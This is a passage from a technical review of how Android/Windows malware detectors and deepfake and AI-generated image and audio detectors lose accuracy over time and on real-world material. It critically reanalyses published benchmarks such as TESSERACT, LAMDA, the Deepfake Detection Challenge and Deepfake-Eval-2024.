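Rejection needs no labels for retraining, but someone still has to inspect the quarantined apps, which made up 15% of all test apps for Drebin and 17% for DeepDrebin. Kan and colleagues also tried changing the share of malware in the training data, which requires no extra labeling or inspection. Raising it to 55% reduced the number of malware apps Drebin missed from 13,251 to 10,409, but false alarms rose from 3,201 to 12,053, and the AUT barely changed.

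### Two collections that both follow the rules

TESSERACT's rules remove some ways of inflating a score, but the score still depends on the dataset. *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) examined two collections that follow the rules, APIGraph and Transcendent. As described earlier, five detectors scored differently on the two collections for the same years. Transcendent has the same size and period as Kan and colleagues' sample, and its first three years come from the 2019 TESSERACT study.

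Chow and colleagues trained each detector on one year's data, computed its AUT on the next year's, and then repeated this, moving both years forward one at a time. The table gives the average AUT. Its last column is for a new collection that they built following their own recommendations, using only apps from Google Play.

| Detector | APIGraph, 2014–2018 | Transcendent, 2014–2018 | New collection, 2021–2023 |
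|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| MalScan | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| RAMDA | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| HCC | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Switching between the two older collections changed every detector's score by 0.16 to 0.21. On APIGraph, HCC seems close to solving the problem. On the new collection the same design scores 0.59, but the years are also different, and that score is an average over only two pairs of years.

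The largest effect Chow and colleagues found came from the app markets. Drebin's F1 was 0.776 when they trained and tested it on Google Play apps, but 0.265 when they tested it on apps from other markets. This experiment ignored dates, so age did not cause the drop. When the ordinary apps came from Google Play and the malware from other markets, in both training and test data, Drebin scored 0.899. When they swapped the markets in the test data, it scored 0.082. The detector had largely learned where an app came from. In APIGraph, nearly all the ordinary apps are on Google Play and 82% of the malware comes from the VirusShare repository, so the same shortcut probably contributes to its high scores.

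The dates themselves can also be wrong. Transcendent uses the date stored in an app's code file, which is roughly when the app was built. The day AndroZoo collected the app from a market is closer to its publication date, with a median delay of five days after release on Google Play. All five detectors held steady through 2017 and the first half of 2018 when apps were dated by build, but the same detectors declined on the same apps when the collection date was used. TESSERACT also relied on build dates, so it may have understated how fast detectors age.

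Two teams using the same method to select malware by build date could get different datasets in different years, because AndroZoo keeps adding malware built years earlier. A sample of 2014–2018 malware drawn in 2025 contained a different mix of families from one that reproduced what was available in 2017 and 2019.

Another factor is the choice of training and test years, which can change which detector scores higher. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. On Transcendent, Drebin beat DeepDrebin by 0.79 to 0.52 when they trained on 2016 and tested on 2017. Starting a year later, DeepDrebin won by 0.82 to 0.64. Either result alone would have supported a claim that one detector was better. Chow and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the mean AUT over several starting years, together with its standard deviation.

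The remaining factors are the labelling threshold and the size of the collection. Raising the threshold from four antivirus detections to 15 hardly changed the mix of malware families but did change which markets the malware came from. By their estimate, a representative sample needs about 650 malicious apps a month, while the two older collections average 373 and 439.

### A decade of Android apps

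*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) assembled just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, for which AndroZoo had no valid entries. It trained four standard classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. Its later tests cover 2016–2017 and 2018–2025. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) covered the same years with 858,859 apps and described each in three ways: its code and manifest, its behaviour when run in an isolated environment, and the network of calls between its functions. The table gives results for LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees.

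| Test period | LAMDA, F1 | LAMDA, malware missed | LAMDA, AUC | McNdroid, code features only, F1 | McNdroid, best combination, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 0.975 | 2% | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.926 |
| Soon after | 0.595 | 51% | 0.741 | 0.403 | 0.397 |
| Long after | 0.472 | 64% | 0.780 | 0.357 | 0.479 |

Nearly all of the drop in performance comes from missed malware. In LAMDA, the false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. Between the two later periods, AUC rose slightly while F1 kept falling, so some of that drop in F1 probably comes from a decision threshold that no longer fits the data.

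The yearly curve drops steeply from 2016 to 2017 and from 2023 to 2024, with a partial recovery in 2019–2022. Haque and colleagues interpret the drops as large shifts in the apps, but a shortage of malware in the test data may also have contributed. They aimed for equal numbers of malicious and ordinary apps, contrary to TESSERACT's rule, but could not find enough malware for 2017 and for 2023 onwards. F1 falls when malware becomes rarer, even if the detector works as well as before. A detector that catches 40% of malware and flags 2% of ordinary apps would score 0.56 if half the apps were malicious and 0.45 if one in twenty were. The rise in missed malware shows that the decay is real, but the shape of the curve partly reflects how much malware the researchers could collect.

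Results again depend on the collection. The same classifiers declined much less on APIGraph, where LightGBM's F1 went from 0.860 to 0.668 and then 0.682. LAMDA and McNdroid draw on the same repository, with the same labelling rule and similar code features, yet LightGBM scored 0.595 on one and 0.403 on the other soon after training. McNdroid removed more than 40% of apps because it kept only those that all three of its analyses could process. It also built its feature list from 2013 apps alone, while LAMDA's list seems to draw on the training portions of every year, which would let a little information about later apps into the features.

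Combining the three descriptions seems to help over long time gaps, where it raised LightGBM's F1 by 12 points. However, Kamol and colleagues report the best combination for each classifier and period, which an operator could pick only with labelled apps from the future. The scores also vary by more than 20 points around their averages, so the gain may be smaller than it looks.

Averages over all malware also hide differences between families. Only ten families appear in every year of LAMDA up to 2024. Several of them, including Airpush and Plankton, kept mostly the same features, while others, such as Umpay, changed abruptly around 2017–2018. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) similarly found that no measure of change behaved the same way across families, and that results depended on the length of the time windows.

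Regular updates don't necessarily stop the decline. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested ten Android classifiers on the Hypercube dataset. Its apps date from 2021 to 2024 and come from a single market, and 10% are malware. They updated each classifier every month with 50 to 400 newly labelled apps, but every classifier's monthly F1 still trended downwards, however many apps were labelled. The decline was mild on the Transcendent dataset, and there was none on APIGraph or another AndroZoo sample.

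They also tested whether the classifiers' uncertainty scores identified their likely errors, since both active learning and rejection rely on this. The classifier with the highest F1 never had the most reliable uncertainty ranking. For most classifiers, rejecting the most uncertain apps lowered F1 on the rest. The exceptions included all four versions of the rejection method that Kan and colleagues had used, which improved F1 at every budget. CADE treats apps unlike the training data as the most uncertain, but its errors were concentrated among apps that closely resembled that data. So rejection can work, but the gains in the TESSERACT table don't carry over to other ways of measuring uncertainty.

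### Windows files and malware built to evade detection

Windows detectors seem to age more slowly. Kan and colleagues trained a classifier on three months of EMBER, a dataset of Windows programs from 2017 and 2018, and got an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. They attribute the slower decay to the slower development of Windows. Most of the fall came at the start of 2018, and EMBER's creators had deliberately put harder malware into that year's data, so the result reflects both the passage of time and that choice. Detection of malicious PDF files showed almost no decay, with an AUT of 0.97, but that test covered only ten weeks.

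In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 of a classifier built on EMBER's features fell only from 0.948 to 0.905 between mid-2023 and the end of 2024. These tests cover a much shorter period than LAMDA's, and LAMDA's classifiers also did well until the test moved past their training years, so test length may partly explain the difference between the Windows and Android results.

The largest recent test not limited to Android is *EMBER2024* (2025), by Joyce, Zak and colleagues, with 3.2 million files of six types, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. They collected the same number of files in each of 64 consecutive weeks, trained on the first 52 weeks and tested on the last 12. The AUC was 0.997, so a gap of up to three months did little harm to detection.

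The same classifier did worse on 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product had detected at first, with an AUC of 0.954. The area under its precision–recall curve, a measure close to average precision, fell from 0.997 to 0.572. Part of this drop occurred because only about 2% of the files in this test were malicious, compared with half in the ordinary test. The 6,315 files came from all 64 weeks, including the training period, so they were hard to detect mainly because they were evasive, not because of their age.

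The same caution applies to new families. Joyce and colleagues found 75 families in the test weeks that were absent from training, and report an area of 0.899 for them. They conclude that performance clearly degrades on new families. But these files made up less than 1% of that test, and at such a low share even a detector that handled new families equally well would score below 0.997. An AUC for the new families would have shown whether performance fell.

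Evasive files are common partly because malware authors test their work. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that they often submit early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal and keep changing the code until no scanner flags it. A time-ordered test on old data includes the changes that authors made in response to the scanners of the day, but not those they would have made in response to the detector under test had it been deployed.

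### Image generators in order of release

Images rarely carry a trustworthy creation date, but generators have release dates. *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images* (Epstein, Jain and colleagues, 2023) put well-known generators in order of release, trained a detector on the first several and tested it on the ones that came next. This imitates the position of a developer who can collect fakes only from generators already released.

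The ProGAN detector worked on StyleGAN2 but did little better than guessing on later kinds of generator, which suggests that image detectors can stay accurate for a while and then fail abruptly when the technology changes. Android malware detectors instead lost accuracy over several years and sometimes regained some of it, partly because old malware families continue to circulate. A 2018 test of a detector trained on 2014 data still includes some familiar malware, whereas a test on a new image generator includes no fakes from the generators used in training.

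Detectors in the two fields fail in a similar way. LAMDA's classifiers raised few false alarms but missed most of the new malware, and the ProGAN detector labelled unfamiliar fakes real. The published figures can't be used to compare how quickly the detectors decline, because malware researchers report F1, usually with malware in the minority, and image researchers mostly report accuracy or average precision on roughly balanced sets. The ProGAN detector's later accuracy of 53% would mean it caught about 6% of fakes, if half the images were fake and it flagged no real ones. LAMDA's classifier still caught 36% of malware after several years.

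Malware detectors and image detectors are also hard to update for different reasons. To label new malware, an analyst has to inspect it or wait for antivirus companies to agree on a label. Anyone with access to a new image generator can produce thousands of correctly labelled fakes on the day of its release, but it is hard to get access to generators that their makers keep private and to notice the ones that nobody announced.

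A test that orders generators by release date doesn't account for how much people use each one. Someone making an image in 2026 may well use a program from 2023. Suppose 60% of the fakes on a platform come from generators in a detector's training data, 30% from close relatives and 10% from an entirely new kind, and the detector catches 95%, 70% and 10% of them. It catches 79% of all the fakes on the platform, but a benchmark that weighted the three groups equally would give 58%. The benchmark could just as easily overestimate the detector if the new generator quickly became the most popular.

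Release dates also don't account for modified versions, changed settings or editing after generation, all of which can change a detector's score without a new release. They apply only to the fakes, but real photographs also change as phones process pictures more heavily and platforms adopt new compression formats. TESSERACT accounts for the equivalent change in software by requiring ordinary apps from the same months as the malware. A test that adds new generators each year but keeps the same real photos can't show whether the detector has started to flag ordinary pictures from newer phones.

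## Tests on hidden and field-collected material

Outside malware research, most of the tests described so far used fakes that researchers had made or chosen, and other teams could often see the test items before reporting a score. Competition organisers can keep the test items secret so that teams can't tune to them. To get fakes that no researcher chose, they have to collect what strangers have made and posted. The largest deepfake competition did both.

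### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook, now Meta, ran the DeepFake Detection Challenge from December 2019 to March 2020, with $1 million in prizes. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, 2020) filmed paid actors who had agreed to have their faces swapped. The training set had 119,154 ten-second clips, 84% of them fake. A public leaderboard scored each entry on 4,000 clips of other actors. The final ranking used 10,000 clips that participants never saw, because teams submitted code and the organisers ran it. Half of these clips showed actors from the same project who had not appeared before, and half came from the internet.

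In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, 2,114 teams submitted 35,109 models. According to Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the best model on the public clips scored 82.56%, and the winner on the hidden clips scored 65.18%. These scores belong to different models, so the 17-point gap is not one detector's drop in score. The winner, Selim Seferbekov's entry, had been fourth on the public leaderboard, and the entries that finished second to fifth had been 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th. It's also unclear what the percentages measure, because the results page gives them as accuracy, while Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020) gives the same two numbers as average precision.

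The official ranking used log loss, which is easier to interpret. For each clip, a detector states a probability that the clip is fake, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Answering 50% every time costs 0.69 per clip. Giving a fake a 1% chance of being fake costs 4.6, so the metric punishes confident mistakes heavily. Dolhansky and colleagues report the loss separately for the two halves of the hidden set:

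| Team, in final order | Log loss, actors' clips | Log loss, internet clips |
|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| WM | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NtechLab | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| The Medics | 0.216 | 0.662 |

The five winners did well on hidden clips of new actors, so hiding the clips did not by itself hurt their results much. On the internet clips, they did only about as well as a program that answers 50% every time. NtechLab had the lowest loss of the five on the actors' clips and the highest on the internet clips.

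The five teams' order on one half is nearly the reverse of their order on the other. This could happen even if skill on the two kinds of clip were unrelated, because a team needed a low total to reach the top five, so one that was weaker on one half had to be stronger on the other. The reversal therefore doesn't show that skill on one kind of clip harms skill on the other. Across all submissions, Dolhansky and colleagues found that models with good scores on the actors' clips tended to have good scores on the internet clips too.

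The detectors ranked the internet clips clearly better than guessing, with a best AUC of 0.734, but were far too confident about many of them. Dolhansky and colleagues take the AUC as evidence that a detector trained only on their dataset can generalise to real deepfakes, while Meta AI, in its summary of the results, calls detection an unsolved problem. Both descriptions are fair, but the second matters more to a platform, because at a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the internet fakes, only 54% of the clips the winning model flagged were fake.

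Later competitions also used a hidden test. *DFGC 2022* (2022) reports that most of the eight finalists missed fakes more often than they raised false alarms. In *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026), the organisers released the public test set 24 hours before the deadline, allowed one submission, and then ran the leading entries on a private set. The ranking hardly changed, so the leaders had probably not tuned their detectors to the public set. In 2020, the hidden set also contained a kind of video that the public set lacked, so tuning and new material could both have changed the ranking.

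### How Deepfake-Eval-2024 collected its fakes

The most cited recent test on field material is *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Most of its material came from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service that checked media for AI manipulation. Journalists and fact-checkers used the service from April 2024, and the general public from September. Users uploaded a file, pasted a link, or tagged a bot on the social network X. The team also included X posts marked as possibly manipulated in Community Notes, a system that lets users annotate misleading posts.

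The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Chandra and colleagues removed duplicates, as well as images and videos without a photorealistic face. About 61% of the images and 47% of the videos are fake.

Nobody could look up the correct label for most items, so seven people labelled them, three with experience in spotting AI-generated media and four machine-learning interns. They searched for the original source, consulted fact-checkers, and looked for signs of AI such as merged fingers, garbled lettering or lips slightly out of sync with the sound. They labelled an image fake if it had at least three such signs. They also labelled any face swap made in 2023 or later as fake, reasoning that most swaps by then used AI. They marked older swaps "unknown" and left all unknown items out of the dataset.

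To check the labels, the team's lead labelled a random sample a second time. The two labels differed for 6.6% of 243 videos, 7.9% of 342 audio files and 9% of 269 images. Most disagreements were about whether to label an item unknown. One labeller said real and the other fake for 2.1% of the videos, 0.6% of the audio files and none of the images. Chandra and colleagues conclude that a good detector should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy. The agreement between labellers doesn't fully support this conclusion, because both followed the same rules and could make the same mistake.

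### How far the scores fell

Chandra and colleagues ran nine published detectors without retraining them and compared the results with each detector's scores on the test sets from its original paper. UFD is the CLIP-based classifier from Ojha's team.

| Detector | Medium | AUC on original test sets | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 34% |
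| FTCN | video | 0.87 | 0.50 | 43% |
| Styleflow | video | 0.95 | 0.51 | 46% |
| AASIST | audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 57% |
| RawNet2 | audio | 0.99 | 0.53 | 46% |
| P3 | audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 42% |
| UFD | images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 40% |
| DistilDIRE | images | 0.99 | 0.52 | 47% |
| NPR | images | 0.98 | 0.53 | 46% |

According to the abstract, AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. These are relative falls, so a drop from 0.96 to 0.63 counts as 34%, not 33 points. Averaging the last column gives the same figures for audio and images but 41% for video, so the abstract's video figure doesn't match the paper's own table.

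The relative fall in AUC also understates the loss, because an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) repeats the claim that open-source detectors lose roughly half their AUC, but a perfect detector that lost half its AUC would be guessing. Measured from 0.5 upwards, the average video detector lost 89% of its advantage over guessing, the average image detector 92% and the average audio detector 97%.

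Several of the original tests already included unseen generators. AASIST reached its AUC of 1.00 on ASVspoof 2019, where new synthesis systems produced most of the test fakes but the speech comes from the same corpus as the training data. A detector can therefore pass a cross-generator test in the laboratory and still fail on field material, where the genuine items and the processing also change.

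NPR missed 71% of the fake images and flagged 22% of the real ones as fake, a pattern earlier image detectors also showed on new generators. UFD instead flagged almost everything, including 99% of the real images, and P3 flagged every audio clip. Because most of the images are fake, UFD's 63% accuracy is not evidence that it can tell real images from fake ones.

Part of the drop in the audio test may come from the procedure. Three of the detectors handle at most four seconds of sound, so Chandra and colleagues cut each file into four-second pieces and scored those. If each piece is given its file's label, a silent piece of a fake recording counts as fake although it contains no synthetic speech. Even after retraining, the audio detectors were 35% less accurate on silent clips.

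### Which items got into the collection

People often sent media to TrueMedia.org because they couldn't judge it themselves, so both the fakes and the real items are harder to classify than average. A detector probably raises more false alarms on these real photographs than it would on the ordinary pictures that make up most of a platform's traffic. Fakes are also far more common among the submissions, so a much smaller share of the detector's alarms would be correct on a platform.

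The labelling rules have the opposite effect. If a fake had no visible flaws and no fact-checker had examined it, the labellers had little basis for calling it fake and probably excluded it as unknown. The collection therefore contains few of the fakes that people would find hardest to recognise.

For audio, the labelling rules may also favour commercial detectors. When sources didn't establish whether a recording was real, the labellers called it fake only if it sounded synthetic or implausible and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. A fake that most of these products missed was therefore likely to be left out. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the audio labels correlate with existing detectors, and suggest this is one reason commercial audio detectors did so well.

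### Retrained and commercial detectors

Chandra and colleagues then retrained the nine detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The audio detectors improved most, to AUCs between 0.88 and 0.92. AASIST, which had been worse than guessing, reached 0.91. Among the video detectors, GenConViT went from 0.63 to 0.82 and FTCN from 0.50 to 0.71, but Styleflow only from 0.51 to 0.56. The designs of AASIST and GenConViT could evidently represent traces that the detectors had not learned from their original training data.

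The image detectors hardly improved. UFD stayed at 0.56 and DistilDIRE reached 0.56. The paper reports two different AUCs for NPR, 0.73 in the main table and 0.55 in the supplement. In the text, the best accuracy among the image detectors is 0.63, which fits the supplement but not the main table, where NPR's accuracy is 0.69.

An analysis of the errors shows what the usual training sets lack. GenConViT and FTCN were 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from a diffusion model, and retraining cut that gap to 5%. Retraining helped much less with videos in which only some of the faces were fake, where the gap fell from 31% to 17%. When the manipulation was outside the face, such as an altered object, the gap grew from 17% to 35% after retraining. Many video detectors assume that any manipulation affects a face and lasts for the whole video, so adding training examples may not be enough.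 The retrained audio detectors missed 26% more fakes when there was background music, which forgers commonly add.

The team also tested 22 commercial models from seven companies, without saying which result belonged to which company. It ran all of them on a sample and the best three for each medium on the whole collection. The best had these scores:

| Medium | Accuracy | AUC | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of fakes caught |
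|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Audio | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Images | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The supplement lists another image model with a higher accuracy, 0.86, but a slightly lower AUC, 0.88. These are the best of six to eight models per medium, and the rest could be much worse. The second-best video model had an accuracy of 0.66 and the third 0.59. Labeling every video "real" would have given an accuracy of 0.53.

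The best commercial models were only slightly more accurate than the best retrained open detectors, which reached 0.75 on video and 0.86 on audio. But the open detectors had trained on 60% of the same collection, and the companies had not seen the test data, so the commercial scores are better evidence of transfer. For images and audio, they show that a detector can work fairly well on fakes that other people collected. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the companies' advantage comes mainly from their training data.

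### A simple detector with better settings

The poor results for retrained image detectors depended on how the team had trained them. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025), Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung took three standard image networks pretrained on large photo collections, added a simple classifier to each, and retrained them on the same 60% of the Deepfake-Eval-2024 images. Two reached 81% accuracy on the remaining images, and the third reached 79%. The leading commercial model reached 82%, but with 789 test images a one-point difference could easily be chance. The best of the three retrained networks had an AUC of 0.89.

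Training settings had a large effect on accuracy. One network, ViT-b32 with CLIP pretraining, scored 84% on the validation images at the lowest of three learning rates (the size of the steps in which training adjusts a network) and 61% at the highest, the same score as answering "fake" every time. The earlier finding that retrained UFD labels everything fake could therefore reflect poor settings at least as much as a weak method. UFD also leaves the CLIP network unchanged, while Castaneda and colleagues got better results by retraining the whole network.

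About 1,050 training images were enough, so Chandra and colleagues seem to have been wrong to blame the small number of images for the lack of improvement. The reply doesn't affect the other main result. Castaneda and colleagues trained and tested on images collected by the same service in the same year, so their 81% is close to an in-benchmark score. It shows that an operator can build a reasonable detector from a thousand labelled examples of current fakes, but it doesn't show how well that detector would do on the following year's fakes.

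### Political deepfakes

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on political media from a database of incidents that began on social platforms. They selected 232 images and 173 videos posted between 2018 and September 2025, most of them from X. Each item had been verified externally before professional annotators and subject experts labelled it. Some of the real items had been falsely called deepfakes.

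The best detector from a university or government had an AUC of 0.748 on images and 0.737 on videos. Paid tools generally did better than free ones, and most detectors did markedly worse on video than on images. The collection comes mostly from the United States, and it is so small that a difference of a few points between two detectors may be chance. Still, the scores of 0.748 and 0.737 are close to the 0.734 that the best entries reached on internet videos in 2020, and well above the AUCs of about 0.5 that most open detectors had on Deepfake-Eval-2024. Field collections evidently differ, so no single one gives a detector's real-world accuracy.

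The study also compared the images' frequency spectra, which show how much fine and coarse detail an image contains. The political fakes differed from laboratory fakes, as expected, but the real political images also differed substantially from the real images in laboratory datasets. One common source of real faces for these datasets is a set of sharp 1,024-pixel portraits in a lossless format. Nearly 87% of the political images were at 720p or 480p, probably because platforms shrink and compress what users upload. Even the real political images would therefore differ from the training data of a detector trained on those portraits.

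### Detectors as their users download them

Moderators who download a published detector seldom have the labelled data to retrain it. In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the company scam.ai, tested 23 versions of 16 published detectors without modifying them, using a threshold of 0.5 throughout. The twelve test datasets contain images from 291 generators, including recent commercial ones, but most of the datasets are benchmark collections rather than material from circulation.

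Average accuracy was 87% on images from ProGAN, 73% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 31% on DALL-E 3, 24% on Midjourney v7, 21% on Flux Dev and 18% on Adobe's Firefly v4. Accuracy this far below 50% would be strange on an equal mix of real and fake images, so the figures for single generators probably cover only fakes. In that case, the detectors misclassified an average of 82% of Firefly's images as real.

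Results varied widely around these averages. SAFE, one of the best detectors on older benchmarks, correctly classified nearly 100% of GPT-4o's images but only 3% of those in MNW, a collection of fakes from 46 generators. One version of another detector, DRCT, correctly classified 96% of the MNW images. Because MNW contains only fakes, a detector could also score that high by flagging nearly everything. On WildFake, the same version of DRCT scored 53%, about what it would get by doing that on an equal mix of real and fake images.

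The ranking of detectors also changed with the dataset. Ren and colleagues measured how well the rankings on each pair of datasets agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.52. The rankings on GenImage, which many papers use as their test, and on MNW had a correlation of −0.06, so a detector's rank on GenImage did not predict its rank on MNW. The rank of the best detector overall, Community Forensics, varied less than the ranks of the others.

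Tests on new fakes made to imitate field material give similar results. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, generated more than 500,000 deepfake images with current methods, and fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 0.60. Despite the title, the researchers made the fakes themselves, so they could be sure of the labels and build a large sample. However, these fakes may differ from what people post.

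### Good ranking, bad threshold

In Ren and colleagues' results, accuracy and AUC mostly rose and fell together, but some detectors had an AUC above 0.8 and an accuracy below 50% on the same dataset. Such a detector scores most fakes higher than most real images, but its threshold for classifying an image as fake is in the wrong place.

The clearest examples come from *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 36 systems on 79 fake and 21 real images and named the companies. The images are deliberately difficult, with face swaps that leave the rest of a selfie untouched, stills from video generators, and photographs edited with a phone's AI tools. Every system was tested at a threshold of 0.5. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

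| System | Type | AUC | Fakes caught (of 79) | Real images passed (of 21) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | commercial | 0.979 | 77 (of 78) | 18 | 96% |
| TruthScan | commercial | 0.923 | 28 | 21 | 49% |
| Hive | commercial | 0.900 | 24 | 21 | 45% |
| Reality Defender | commercial | 0.890 | 66 | 19 | 85% |
| DRCT | open | 0.866 | 28 | 19 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | language model | 0.791 | 28 | 21 | 49% |
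| dima806 | open | 0.655 | 79 | 2 | 81% |

Hive and Reality Defender rank images about equally well, but one catches 24 fakes and the other 66. The freely available classifier dima806 ranks images worst in the table and calls nearly everything fake. Because 79% of the images are fake, it is still more accurate than four of the six systems that rank images better, including Hive and TruthScan. A customer who chose by accuracy alone would prefer it to those four.

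Hive's and TruthScan's caution may be deliberate. Where fakes are rare, a company has good reason to accept many missed fakes in return for few false alarms. The study also chose the 0.5 threshold itself, and a company may recommend a different one to its customers. Flagging none of the 21 real images doesn't prove that false alarms are rare, since a detector that flagged 13% of real images would still have about a 5% chance of that result. Also, 78 of the 100 images were no more than 256 pixels on the longer side, which removes much of the fine detail that some detectors rely on.

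Moving the threshold would help Hive and TruthScan on this set, but choosing the new value requires labelled examples of the new material. Speech researchers usually avoid this problem by reporting the equal error rate, which uses the test labels to set the threshold. In *Reality Check*, Schäfer and Steinebach (2026) measured what happens when the threshold has to be set without those labels. They tested five detectors trained on ASVspoof 5, a successor of the 2019 dataset, on two social media collections, including In-the-Wild from Müller and Czempin's team.

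They tried four thresholds. The first balances the two kinds of error on In-the-Wild itself, which an operator couldn't do. The other three can be set in advance: the value that balances the errors on the ASVspoof 5 test set, the value that gives the highest F1 on that set, and a probability of 0.5.

The published F1 scores appear to mix two definitions. The scores at the first threshold match the F1 for genuine recordings alone, while the others match the average of the F1 for genuine recordings and the F1 for fakes. The 91% in the study's headline result, a fall from 91% to 78% or 65% for the best detector, is therefore slightly too high. The table uses the average throughout, so its first F1 column is recalculated from the equal error rates.

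| Detector | Equal error rate | F1, threshold from the test labels | F1, balanced on ASVspoof 5 | F1, probability 0.5 | F1, best on ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST with Wav2Vec2 | 10.6% | 89% | 78% | 65% | 88% |
| Nes2Net | 13.7% | 86% | 85% | 65% | 86% |
| Whisper-based | 22.9% | 76% | 69% | 46% | 69% |
| AASIST | 26.1% | 73% | 49% | 67% | 44% |

The fifth detector, RawNet3, had an equal error rate of 62%, worse than guessing.

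The equal error rate is the same across each row because only the threshold changes, not the scores. Depending on the threshold, the best detector loses between 1 and 24 points of F1. At a probability threshold of 0.5, plain AASIST beats the version with Wav2Vec2, a pre-trained speech network, although it ranks recordings much worse. A well-chosen threshold from ASVspoof 5 carried over almost perfectly to In-the-Wild for Nes2Net and for AASIST with Wav2Vec2, but no threshold chosen on ASVspoof 5 worked for plain AASIST. Its balancing threshold was 5.61 on ASVspoof 5 and 1.94 on In-the-Wild, so its scores had shifted between the two collections.

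The other collection, SocialDF, consists mainly of Instagram videos. On the first four seconds of each, every detector had an equal error rate of about 48% or more. Using the whole recording lowered the best rate to 38%. Schäfer and Steinebach examined three detectors further, and on whole recordings with a threshold of 0.5, all three labelled every recording genuine. They suggest newer synthesis methods or the platform's processing as causes. The labels may be another, since SocialDF marks whole videos as deepfakes, and a video with a swapped face can keep its original sound. The test would count a speech detector as wrong for correctly calling such a recording genuine.

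## Experiments on what improves transfer

A developer can't tell from a low score on field material what to change. To find out, researchers have to alter one part of the training, keep the rest fixed, and test on generators the detector has not seen. Most of these experiments vary either the training data or how much of a pre-trained network can change during training.

### More generators, same number of images

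Park and Owens built *Community Forensics* to test whether detectors transfer poorly because they train on too few generators. They downloaded 4,763 image generators from Hugging Face and made about 400 images with each. All of these appear to be latent diffusion models, which work on a compressed version of the image, and many are modified copies of Stable Diffusion. Park and Owens added 19 generators of varied design, with about 40,000 images each, and kept another 21 for testing, 11 of them commercial. The full collection has 2.7 million generated images from 4,803 generators.

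Adding generators to a training set usually adds images too, so either change could explain a gain. To separate the two effects, Park and Owens fixed the training set at 100,000 images and varied the number of downloaded generators it drew on from 3 to 3,333, repeating each draw ten times. At 3,333, each generator contributed at most 30 images. Performance on unseen generators rose steadily with the number of training generators and began to flatten beyond about 1,000. The gain was largest on generative adversarial networks (GANs, the older design behind ProGAN) and on diffusion models that work directly on pixels, although the training fakes included neither type.

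The downloaded models share a basic design but differ in their settings, image processing and the kinds of images they produce. When the training data includes fakes from many of these models, the fakes don't all share an incidental feature such as a fixed image size, so the detector probably has to rely on more general traces. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

Adding images helped much less than adding generators. Detectors trained on 1,000 randomly chosen generators beat detectors trained on 10 popular ones at every training set size, and performance began to plateau at about 27,000 images. The kind of generator also mattered. On commercial generators, a detector trained on the 19 hand-picked models beat one trained on the thousands of downloaded models, although the downloaded set has more than twice as many images. Training on both sets worked best.

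On the 21 held-out generators, the best detector reached an average precision of 0.991 and an accuracy of 92.5%, compared with 0.938 and 85.7% for a detector trained on GenImage. The two also differ in network and input resolution, so the gap can't be attributed to training data alone. The best detector also came first overall in Ren and colleagues' independent comparison, which is better evidence that it transfers well. Even so, Park and Owens consider the error rates of such detectors too high for many important uses.

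### When variety makes a detector worse

Qin, Ji and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* that adding generators to the training data raises accuracy at first and then lowers it. They built training sets of 8,000 photographs and 8,000 fakes, with the fakes drawn from one, two, four or eight generators, and another set with two images from each of several thousand generators. The drop was largest for a simple classifier on top of a frozen CLIP network, whose weights stay fixed during training.

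They measured this accuracy on validation images from the same mixture of generators. The result therefore shows that images from thousands of generators are harder to separate from photographs than images from one generator. It doesn't contradict Park and Owens, who tested on generators outside the training data.

Qin and colleagues tested transfer more directly by training several published designs on the same set of about 550,000 images. Nearly all the images came from a reduced version of Community Forensics that includes all its generators. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four benchmarks. The averages for the original versions of the detectors are calculated from the published scores.

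| Detector | As its developers trained it | Retrained on thousands of generators |
|---|---|---|
| UFD (classifier on frozen CLIP) | 77.3 | 59.8 |
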